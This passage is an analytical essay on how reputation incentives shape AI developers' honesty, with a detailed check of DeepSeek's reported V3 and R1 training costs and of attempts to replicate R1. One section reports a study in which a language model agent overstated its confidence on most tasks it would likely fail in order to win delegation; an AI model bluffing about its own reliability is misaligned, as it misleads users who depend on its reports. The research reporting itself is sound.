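In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) considered a firm that sells to a series of customers, each of whom buys once but can see everything the firm did before. They proved that a sufficiently patient firm does nearly as well as if it could commit in advance to its best policy. If a developer's best policy is honesty, then a record of true statements must eventually persuade readers.

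The proof puts a limit on how long readers can go on doubting. Let μ be the probability that readers give at the start to the developer being one that always tells the truth, say 5%. Call any period in which they think a true report less than 80% likely a period of disbelief, and call that 80% η. If the report turns out to be true, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, tells readers to divide their 5% by the probability they had given to a true report. It rises to at least 6.25%, then to at least 7.8% after the next such surprise, and so on. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, the number of periods of disbelief is at most

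ln μ / ln η = ln 0.05 / ln 0.8 ≈ 13.4

So an honest developer faces at most 13 such periods, not necessarily in a row. If readers started at 0.1% instead of 5%, the limit would be only 30.

How long 13 periods last depends on how often the developer publishes. Manea's lecture slides *Reputation* (2016) give the resulting guarantee that a developer that earns nothing when readers disbelieve it will get at least a share δ¹³ of what full trust would be worth. If the developer values next year's payoff at 0.8 of this year's and readers check its claims monthly, it is guaranteed about 79% of that value. With one checked claim a year, it is guaranteed only about 5%. A start-up may not last 13 periods. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) makes this point about games that can end early, where the expected number of rounds may be smaller than the number a firm needs to build a reputation.

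The result depends on readers learning whether each report was true before the next one appears. Outsiders can often check benchmark scores in time, because they can test a released model within days. They can't check development costs that never become public, so reporting thirteen such figures does no more to build a developer's reputation than reporting one.

The theorem also assumes that each customer reacts only to the current offer. Most buyers and journalists behave roughly like this, but a regulator plans ahead. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, explains that a patient audience may suspect that the firm will behave well only until it has earned their trust. A regulator that inspects a developer every year and always finds its reports accurate learns that the developer is honest under inspection, but not what the developer would do if the inspections stopped.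 The regulator may therefore reasonably keep inspecting, however good the record is.

### Building credibility in order to spend it

A record of true statements is weaker evidence about a new claim when the stakes differ. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person builds credibility by giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point can gain by using that credibility to deceive. In the example with a limit of 45, a developer tells the truth when a lie would bring in 5 or 20, and lies when one would bring in 60. If a large share sale depended on a developer's eleventh claim, investors could infer very little about it from ten accurate benchmark tables. The accurate tables may even make the lie more profitable, because investors who trust a developer will pay more on the strength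 of its claims.

Sobel's argument assumes that a liar can wait for a valuable opportunity. AI developers often can, since most of their announcements are routine and a few coincide with fundraising. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the developer has much more to gain from lying than it did before.

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a seller that can erase bad entries from its record. As its good record grows longer, the seller's reputation improves, but it becomes less likely to supply high quality and has more reason to erase a bad entry. This is because another good entry adds little to a long record, while a bad one would do more damage. AI developers can revise a web page or withdraw a report, but they can't erase the copies that other people have saved.

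### Lies that look like honest mistakes

So far, outsiders who examined a false claim could tell it was a lie. Forecasts and safety assessments are harder to judge, because an honest developer will also get some of them wrong. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (1992), Benabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to people with noisy private information, such as company insiders and stock-market gurus. They showed that these people can mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

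A numerical example shows how slowly the public learns whether a developer is honest. An honest developer makes yes-or-no forecasts from information that is right 80% of the time. An opportunistic developer has the same information but forecasts the opposite whenever that is profitable, which is one forecast in five. Its forecasts are therefore right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Readers who were 90% sure they were dealing with the honest developer would still be about 85% sure after one wrong forecast. On average, the opportunistic developer could make about 55 forecasts, including 11 lies, before these readers thought it as likely to be opportunistic as honest.

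Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) proved in *The Confidence Game* that complete honesty can be unstable for the same reason. In their two-period model, an AI agent tells a user how confident it is about a task, and the user decides whether to delegate it. The agent earns a fee whenever it gets the task. If the user expected honest reports, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent would then bluff because it could do so without losing her trust.

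How much the agent bluffs depends on how fragile the user's trust is. If the trust would survive a failure, the agent claims high confidence every time, however patient it is. If one failure could destroy the trust, a patient agent bluffs on only some of the hard tasks, and it bluffs more often when the user has more faith in its honesty. An impatient agent bluffs on all the hard tasks once it values the present fee more than the next fee multiplied by the chance of failing.

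Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's position and told it the true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. A user who took its reports at face value lost 68% of what she could have gained from delegating. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would still suffer 71% of that loss, because she couldn't tell a bluff from an honest report. A language model playing a game is poor evidence about how company managers behave, but the argument about bad luck applies to any seller whose honest predictions sometimes fail.

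Noise can also wear down an excellent reputation. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a firm whose customers see only unreliable signs of what it does. In the forecasting example, readers who are 99.9% sure of a developer's honesty are still 99.8% sure after a wrong forecast. The developer therefore loses almost nothing by lying once more, so it keeps lying, and readers eventually learn what kind of developer it is. Levine and Fudenberg's result is still correct, because it concerns average profit counted from the start, and a firm can do very well for years before its reputation fades.

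The result that reputations fade assumes that any outcome can follow either honest or dishonest behaviour. That assumption fits forecasts of AI progress and judgements about rare dangers. It fits scores on a downloadable model much less well, because outsiders can rerun the test until the noise is small. When customers can see exactly what a firm did, a single lie exposes the firm, and fear of exposure can sustain its reputation indefinitely.

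Cripps and colleagues suggest that a firm's reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing doubt about what kind of firm it is. A change of leadership can renew that doubt. If readers think new managers might be less scrupulous than the old ones, they keep paying attention to each result, and the developer has to keep earning their trust.

### Promises are easier to protect than facts

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, asked when a firm can profit from a reputation for keeping its word. In their model, the firm announces what it intends to do, and customers can see whether it kept its earlier promises. In their example, the firm's costs are low half the time and high otherwise. Supplying high quality earns the firm 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when they are high, so always supplying high quality earns nothing on average. If customers believe its announcements,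 the firm can promise high quality only when costs are low, and admit to low quality and sell nothing when they are high. It then earns 0.5 on average.

A patient firm can get nearly the full benefit of credible promises if any action has some chance of proving impossible and the firm nearly always knows in advance what it will be able to do. Firms sometimes break promises they meant to keep. For example, the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses abroad then made high bonuses hard to pay. If this happened often, customers couldn't tell whether a firm that broke a promise had been unable or unwilling to keep it.

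A developer's promise to publish test results before each release fits this model fairly well, because anyone can see whether the results appeared on time. A promise to stop training if a model becomes dangerous fits poorly, because outsiders may not know whether the danger arose and the developer can't be sure years in advance what stopping would involve. Fudenberg and colleagues leave out reputations for reporting facts, partly because facts can be hard to verify afterwards. They add that a reputation for truthful reports wouldn't by itself guarantee the firm the same benefit. So their theorem doesn't show that a developer will report its training costs honestly.

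Reputation might make some legal duties unnecessary. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, asked whether it can replace legal commitment for an institution that makes regular public announcements. Earlier theory implies that the institution does about as well as if the law bound it, provided it is almost perfectly patient and the public thinks it could be any of many different types. An AI developer that may need new money within a year is far from perfectly patient, so a legal penalty could still add a good deal.

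### Why customers stay with developers that exaggerate

Someone might object that reputation can't matter much, because customers keep buying from developers caught exaggerating. Meta, for example, still had users after it entered a different version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard from the one it released.

However, a developer's sales are a poor measure of how much customers believe its claims. A company that has tried a model on its own documents knows how well the model handles them and may not care about the developer's benchmark scores. In the honesty condition, π is only the part of the developer's income that depends on people believing its claims. That part may be small for benchmark scores, and if it is, the condition predicts that developers will exaggerate them even for a small gain. Customers rely more on the developer's word for claims they can't test by using the product,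 such as a promise not to train on their data, so a developer caught lying about one of these could lose much more.

The objection is stronger when customers have few alternatives. If only a few developers sell models of similar quality and all of them exaggerate, a disappointed buyer can't switch to an honest one. The penalty is also weaker if customers eventually trust the developer again. In the example where permanent distrust deters lies worth up to 45, distrust that lasts only three periods deters lies worth up to about 12.

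Short memories can make trust in a firm rise and fall in a cycle. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers can see only a limited number of past periods. The firm exploits customers once its visible record is clean. Trust then falls and gradually recovers until the firm exploits them again. An AI market with this pattern would have repeated scandals and steady sales, so a better sign that readers had stopped believing a developer would be, for example, customers waiting for outside tests before they signed a contract.

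### Which claims reputation should protect

These models predict that developers will be most accurate about figures that outsiders check often and soon. Frequent checks give a developer many chances to earn trust and reveal repeated lies. Quick checks expose a lie before the developer has raised its money or moved on to another AI model. A benchmark score for a released model should therefore be more reliable than a private estimate of how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research, if the developer would gain equally from inflating either. If developers repeatedly exaggerated scores that anyone could re-test within a week, that would count against the prediction, unless exposure did them very little harm.

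Reputation may keep developers more honest when their claims are easy to check. A fair test of this has to compare how often easy-to-check and hard-to-check claims turn out to be false, counting only those that somebody managed to check. Counting scandals would be misleading. Suppose developers make 100 claims of each kind. Of the easy-to-check claims, 10 are false and outsiders catch half of those. Of the hard-to-check claims, 60 are false and outsiders catch one in twenty. The public would hear of five false claims in the first group and only three in the second, although the second contained six times as many.

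## DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure

In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. Many investors and journalists took this for the whole cost of building the model, and some critics then called it false. DeepSeek published enough other numbers about V3 for anyone to check the figure, and they support it, but the final run was a small part of what the company spent.

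### What DeepSeek published

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek described a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. Its engineers trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek broke down the chip time by stage:

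| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek reported the number of GPU-hours as a fact but assumed the rental price of $2 an hour. It described the cluster as its own, so it probably never paid anyone $5.576 million for the run. The same run would cost $2.8 million at $1 an hour and $11.2 million at $4.

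DeepSeek also stated that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it matters. In one of the excluded experiments, engineers tested training with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. They trained a model about the size of the earlier DeepSeek-V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token, so the two runs together needed about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 8% of the compute used to pre-train V3, or roughly $400,000 at the same cost per operation.

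The table lists $10,000 for post-training but also leaves out the cost of making the model in DeepSeek's R1 series from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. Casper and colleagues' accounting rules would require DeepSeek to count that cost, but the European Commission's guidelines would not.

### How investors read it

The sell-off came a month later. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers. By the following Monday, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17% that day. Its $593 billion loss in market value was a one-day record for Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Fortune (2025) reported falls of over 19% at the chip designer Broadcom and more than 15% at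 the chip manufacturer TSMC.

It's hard to tell how much of this the $5.6 million figure caused. The figure had been public for a month, and investors were also reacting to R1's quality and price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1 model.

Critics soon attacked the figure. Bank of America called it "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* recounts, although DeepSeek had disclosed the omission. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests this was a misunderstanding, since analysts had estimated 50,000 chips across the H100's whole generation, including weaker versions made for China.

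Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his essay *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* made a better comparison because it compared one training run with another. He denied that DeepSeek could "do for $6M what cost US AI companies billions", and said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training run cost about four to nine times as much as DeepSeek's, rather than several hundred times as much.

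DeepSeek is partly responsible for the confusion. The summary at the front of its report says that V3 needed "only" 2.788 million GPU-hours for its "full training", and the caveat comes several pages later. The figure was narrow and DeepSeek disclosed its limits, but many people who repeated it left them out.

### Checking the GPU-hours

The check starts with the model's size, which DeepSeek could hardly misstate because anyone can download V3. Epoch AI multiplied the dimensions in the model's configuration file: 58 layers, 256 experts per layer, and three 2,048-by-7,168 matrices per expert. The product is about 654 billion parameters. Each token goes to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so it uses about 20 billion of those parameters. Adding the 17 billion parameters outside those experts gives the 37 billion per token that DeepSeek reported.

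The rest follows from the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token:

1. Compute: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Time: 2,664,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,300 hours, or 54 days.
3. Speed: 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2,664,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion operations per second on each chip.
4. Utilisation: 343 trillion ÷ a peak of 1,500 trillion ≈ 23%.

If DeepSeek had greatly understated its GPU-hours, the implied speed would be impossibly high. With 500,000 GPU-hours, for example, each chip would have needed to perform about 1,800 trillion operations per second, which is more than the assumed peak. The reported hours imply 23% of that peak, which is not suspicious. Epoch AI finds it more puzzling that the run was so expensive, and explains that mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently because the chips must keep sending tokens to one another.

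The peak in step 4 depends on Epoch AI's assumption about which version of the H800 DeepSeek used. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, later reported a measured speed of 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit peak, which Epoch AI uses, is twice as high, so utilisation by that measure was about 19%. That is slightly below the usual range but close to what other developers have reported for recent runs.

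Zhao and colleagues' other figures also fit the original report. They measured 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. They also counted 250 billion operations per token, a little more than the simple rule gives. Multiplying that by the daily tokens and dividing by the chips and the seconds in a day gives 385 trillion operations per second per chip, the speed they measured. These numbers also come from DeepSeek, so they aren't independent evidence. But if DeepSeek had invented them, it would have had to make them fit a table it had published five months earlier.

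Comparing V3 with other developers' runs is more informative. The table applies the six-FLOP rule to three models trained on Nvidia chips of the same generation. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* provides the GPU-hours for Meta's Llama, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) provides those for the Swiss model Apertus.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Operations per second per chip |
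|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million | 340 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.8 million | 340 trillion |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | 290 trillion |

DeepSeek's chips did about as much useful calculation per hour as Meta's. V3 needed about a twelfth of the calculation, and so about a twelfth of the chip time, mainly because each token passes through 37 billion parameters rather than the 405 billion in Meta's model. The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported therefore don't imply extraordinary hardware efficiency.

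Some people doubted that so little compute could produce such a good model. Epoch AI points out that the smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as V3 and performed significantly worse. It attributes the difference to V3's newer design, and possibly to better data.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers weaker support. It predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3 and calls the agreement with DeepSeek's figure "remarkably good". But the prediction uses nearly the same calculation, with a guessed amount of training text in place of the reported one. The guess applies a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter to all 671 billion parameters. The same rule would give 0.7 trillion tokens, and a far smaller run, if applied only to the 37 billion active parameters.

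### What the check can't exclude

Nobody can determine the number of training tokens from the finished weights. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 30 trillion tokens and halved both the tokens and the GPU-hours in its report, every ratio above would still look normal even though the true cost was about $11 million.

DeepSeek could also have understated the GPU-hours alone. If the true number were twice as high, utilisation would be about 10%, which is poor but not impossible for this kind of model. If it were ten times as high, utilisation would be about 2%, and a team this skilled would hardly have let such a run continue for months. The check therefore rules out a tenfold understatement of GPU-hours, but not a twofold or threefold one.

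Reporting half the true cost would have gained DeepSeek little, because a final run costing $11 million would still have looked very cheap beside American ones. To report $5.6 million for a run that cost, say, $100 million, DeepSeek would have needed either a false token count that few specialists would have believed or a utilisation close to 1%. Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence of under-reporting. This doesn't show that the figure is correct, but it's about as much as the published numbers can support.

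### What the rest of the money bought

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that the "$6M" in the headlines "is wrong". They compared it to taking one part from a product's bill of materials and calling it the whole cost. Their own figures are hundreds of times larger, because they cover different things:

| What the figure covers | Amount | Who gives it |
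|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| Pre-training experiments for V3 | $11–22 million | Interconnects, converted at $2 an hour |
| One year of the whole company | About $500 million | Interconnects |
| Servers for all purposes | $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them | Patel and colleagues |

The second row is based on a judgement by Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, that experiments probably used two to four times as much compute as the reported run. Laboratories usually test ideas on many small models before they train a large one. When the American institute Ai2 developed the post-training for its Tülu 3 model, it fine-tuned about 1,000 models, only one of which would appear in a table like DeepSeek's. Patel and colleagues add that one component of V3, which reduces the memory the model needs to generate text, took a team several months to develop.

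These estimates don't contradict Epoch AI's finding. Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek has access to about 10,000 H800s, among some 50,000 chips of that generation. Ten thousand chips supply 87.6 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3's reported training would take about 3% of that. A company can own servers worth $1.6 billion and still use $5.6 million of chip time on one run. Charging the full $1.6 billion to V3 would also be a mistake, because DeepSeek shares the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two companies also use them for trading, serving customers and training other models.

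The larger estimates are also much harder to check. Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's chip holdings from their own model of the industry, and DeepSeek has published no accounts that would confirm the total. Outsiders can compare GPU-hours, parameters and tokens for the final run, but they mostly have to trust the analysts about the rest.

Which figure matters depends on the question. A rival can use the $5.6 million to budget for a similar run if it already has V3's design and a skilled team, but not if it is starting from nothing. Nvidia's shareholders wanted to know how many chips developers would buy. The price of one run is a poor guide to that, because developers also buy chips to run experiments and serve customers.

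DeepSeek seems to have given different audiences different impressions of its resources, though its claims don't contradict each other. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use, while in its report it stressed how much it had done with 2,048.

### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model. Epoch AI estimated that training R1 added about $1 million to V3's cost. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left out R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal that the company had more chips than it had suggested.

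In September 2025 DeepSeek published the missing figure in the supplement to its *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, the company supplied the costs during peer review. It used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version trained by reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 per GPU-hour. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a cost of $530,000 for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, also on 512 H800s.

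Like the old figure, the new one covers only part of the cost. It excludes the cost of V3, which R1 depended on, and of earlier experiments on a smaller model. Adding V3's final run brings the total to $5.9 million. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says that DeepSeek made the model "for $300,000", though the article mentions the other $6 million.

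ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* gives the reviewers too much credit when it concludes from the peer review that DeepSeek "appears vindicated". The reviewers could question the method, ask for missing details and try the downloadable model. One of them, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify its algorithms. But to confirm that the chips ran for 198 hours, a reviewer would need the cluster's logs, which journals don't normally ask to see.

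Outsiders can use the added details to check DeepSeek's figures. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers R1-Zero generated during training, and assumed 8,000 steps with 1,024 questions each and 64 answers per question. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and 16 answers per question. That makes about 5.3 million answers, roughly a hundredth of Epoch AI's assumption. Yet the reported cost of R1-Zero, $202,000, is a fifth of Epoch AI's $1 million estimate for that stage. DeepSeek's answer count and cost can both be right only if the chips ran about 20 times less efficiently than Epoch AI assumed, at a utilisation of around 1%. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 came within a factor of four of DeepSeek's figure largely because its large errors on the number of answers and on chip efficiency nearly cancelled out.

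A utilisation of 1% would be very strange in pre-training, but reinforcement learning involves a lot of waiting. DeepSeek generated answers in 650 batches of 8,192, each of which supplied 16 training steps. A batch isn't finished until its longest answer is complete. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 afterwards. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI used, an answer takes 11 minutes to reach the first limit and 22 minutes to reach the second. If the longest answer in every batch reached the limit, generation alone would take about 143 of the reported 198 hours, leaving 55 for grading and training.

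This makes the 198 hours plausible, but the check is looser than the one on V3 because outsiders don't know how fast the model generated text during training. At 100 tokens per second, generation would take only 72 hours.

If DeepSeek's figure is even roughly right, Patel and colleagues misinterpreted its absence. The figure was small, and publishing it in January would have supported the company's claim to be doing more with less. DeepSeek's reason for leaving it out is unclear. Fear of drawing attention to its chips is a poor explanation, since the V3 report had already named them.

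### Would a liar have kept quiet?

Some commentators defended V3's figure by arguing that DeepSeek had no need to risk its reputation on a lie. If it had used far more compute than it wanted to admit, it could have said nothing about compute. They therefore took its decision to publish a number as evidence that the number was true.

DeepSeek could easily have stayed silent about the cost. Islam and Zaman's audit found that most developers of open-weight models don't fully disclose their training compute, and R1 became hugely popular without any cost figure. But the argument accounts only for the risks of lying. Low cost was a large part of what made V3 remarkable, and DeepSeek would have lost the attention this brought if it had stayed silent, so a lie could still have been worth the risk.

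A numerical example shows how much the argument depends on this choice. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have cheap training runs and all of them publish the cost. The other 80 have expensive runs and must either keep quiet or invent a low figure. If 5% of those 80 lie, there are four false figures and 20 true ones, so a published low figure is true 83% of the time. If 25% lie, there are 20 of each, and a published low figure is true only half the time. The argument works only if few developers with expensive runs would lie, and the sceptics doubted that.

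The argument is stronger when a lie is likely to be found out. DeepSeek released the weights and gave outsiders enough numbers to expose a large understatement. Interconnects counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report, and some of them would presumably have known if the chip time was badly wrong. The risk of exposure gives less assurance about the token count, where the arithmetic also fails, than about the rest of the table, because a developer that hid some of its training tokens would be much less likely to be caught.

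The press reported that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had spent $4.6 million on training its Kimi K2 Thinking model, less than DeepSeek's figure for V3. The figure was flattering, but Moonshot hadn't published it, and when asked about it on Reddit in November 2025, chief executive Yang Zhilin said that it "is not an official number" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). Yang added that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments.

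People had begun to judge developers' efficiency by their training costs, so Yang gave up some credit by disowning the $4.6 million figure. This makes the denial easier to believe than a boast would have been. But Yang didn't say whether the true cost was higher or lower, so Moonshot could keep benefiting from the figure without having to defend it.

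## Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1 from its published method

Outsiders can't verify that R1 cost $294,000 to train, but anyone with enough chips can try the method DeepSeek published. Several teams did so in 2025 and confirmed that the method works, but they learned much less about what DeepSeek itself had done.

### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek claimed that a strong base model, one that has only been pre-trained, can learn to reason at length by trial and error, without human examples of reasoning. The model attempts mathematics, coding and logic problems with known answers, and a program marks its attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this training raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 also learned from worked examples, mainly to make its reasoning readable.

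The training algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes 16 answers to each question. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The program then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the wording of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

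The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right, as Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the paper's reviewers, explained to Science News. A model with a 15% chance of solving a problem will get at least one right answer in 16 attempts 93% of the time, while a model with a 1% chance will do so only 15% of the time.

### What other teams had to work with

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, along with an outline of the algorithm and the scoring rules. It released code for running the models but not for training them, and it withheld most of the training data. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* links only to samples of it, and the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives "xxx" as the address where the data will be available.

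The first version of the paper also left out some settings, including the numbers of questions and answers that Epoch AI had to guess. DeepSeek later supplied both numbers and disclosed that R1's first stage of reinforcement learning used a "clip ratio" of 10, which it said was crucial. The clip ratio limits how far one update can raise the probability of a word. Anyone who reproduced R1 with the usual value of 0.2 would have let a word with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2%, while DeepSeek's setting let it rise to 11%.

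### Three attempts

*DAPO* (2025) is the closest test of a specific number. DeepSeek had reported that its method brought Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, to 47% on the AIME. A team from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tsinghua University started from the same model and got only 30%. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, and made five changes of its own:

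| Change, each added to the ones above | AIME score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's algorithm without changes | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Weight every word equally, so that long answers count for more | 42% |
| Drop questions that the model always or never gets right | 50% |

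The second change loosened the clip ratio slightly, from 0.2 to 0.28. The final version beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. That comparison slightly overstates the efficiency gain, because dropping questions means generating extra answers and discarding them, and the step count leaves out that work.

By DeepSeek's own figures, training R1-Zero cost $202,000 for 10,400 steps, or about $19 a step. At that rate, the final ByteDance run of roughly 5,000 steps would have cost about $97,000. The run probably cost less, since the model ByteDance trained was smaller and its answers were shorter, but the estimate leaves out the earlier versions that scored worse.

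Most other teams also used Qwen2.5, which makes their successes less informative. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by researchers in Hong Kong, Beijing and at TikTok, applied the method to ten base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The Qwen models already followed instructions well and reviewed their own work before any reinforcement learning, so some apparent effects of training may have been there from the start. But the researchers also saw small models from other families begin to stop and reconsider their answers, which DeepSeek had called an "aha moment". This is better evidence for the general claim than another success with Qwen.

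In an experiment reported in *Magistral* (2025), the French developer Mistral first trained its Mistral Medium 3 model on about 1.3 million answers generated by R1, some of them from Open-R1, a project by the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME by more than 10 points and brought it level with R1 in mathematics and coding. The experiment supports DeepSeek's claim that reinforcement learning helps, but not its claim that a model can do without examples, since this model had already been trained on R1's answers.

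None of these teams repeated the training at R1's full size of 671 billion parameters. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which appeared about 18 months after R1, applied the approach at a trillion parameters.

### How much the reinforcement learning added

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) questions how important reinforcement learning is. The study found that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could improve a base model more than reinforcement learning did, even with a small number of examples. Distillation also did better in DeepSeek's own tests, where Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on the AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on 800,000 examples produced with R1.

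Kambhampati argues that reinforcement learning mostly takes a right answer that was already among the model's likely answers and makes it the most likely one. DeepSeek partly agrees. It says V3's pre-training text contained a lot of worked reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. So the replications support a narrower claim than the phrase "pure reinforcement learning" suggests, because much of the ability may come from the text the base model was trained on.

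In January 2025, press reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included many OpenAI-generated answers. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be 100% sure R1 hadn't learned from such examples, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them.

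Tunstall's argument shows that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but it doesn't rule out copying. Distillation works so well that even a developer with a sound method could be tempted to use it as a shortcut. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and so can't have learned from the reasoning of such models. The trained version scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. With a model of only 7 billion parameters, the experiment is small enough for a university to repeat.

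### What a replication can't show

A successful replication shows roughly what a training run needs, but not what the original developer spent. DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning failed on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. It also describes two approaches it abandoned: scoring each step of the reasoning, and searching through possible answers as AlphaGo searches through moves in Go. It doesn't say how many runs these failures took or what they cost. Other teams could skip these failed attempts, so their budgets probably understate the cost of finding the method.

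Failed replications are hard to interpret. If the ByteDance team had stopped at 30%, readers couldn't have told whether DeepSeek had exaggerated, DeepSeek had left out a setting, or the team had made mistakes. Suppose readers are 90% sure that a published method works, and that first attempts to reproduce it fail half the time if it works and 95% of the time if it doesn't. One failure lowers their confidence only to 83%, while one success raises it to 99%. Replication is therefore much better at confirming true claims than at exposing false ones, at least while developers leave gaps in their published methods. A developer that made a false claim can also blame failed replications on those gaps.

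### Who pays to replicate

Rivals replicate R1 because they want to use its method. ByteDance and Mistral could have downloaded the model for free, but they needed to know how to train their own models the same way. Academics mainly want a result they can publish, and journals and conferences tend to prefer new findings to confirmations. This may be why *DAPO* presents its work as a new algorithm rather than a check on DeepSeek.

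A claim attracts replicators when, for at least one capable team,

p × V + R > C

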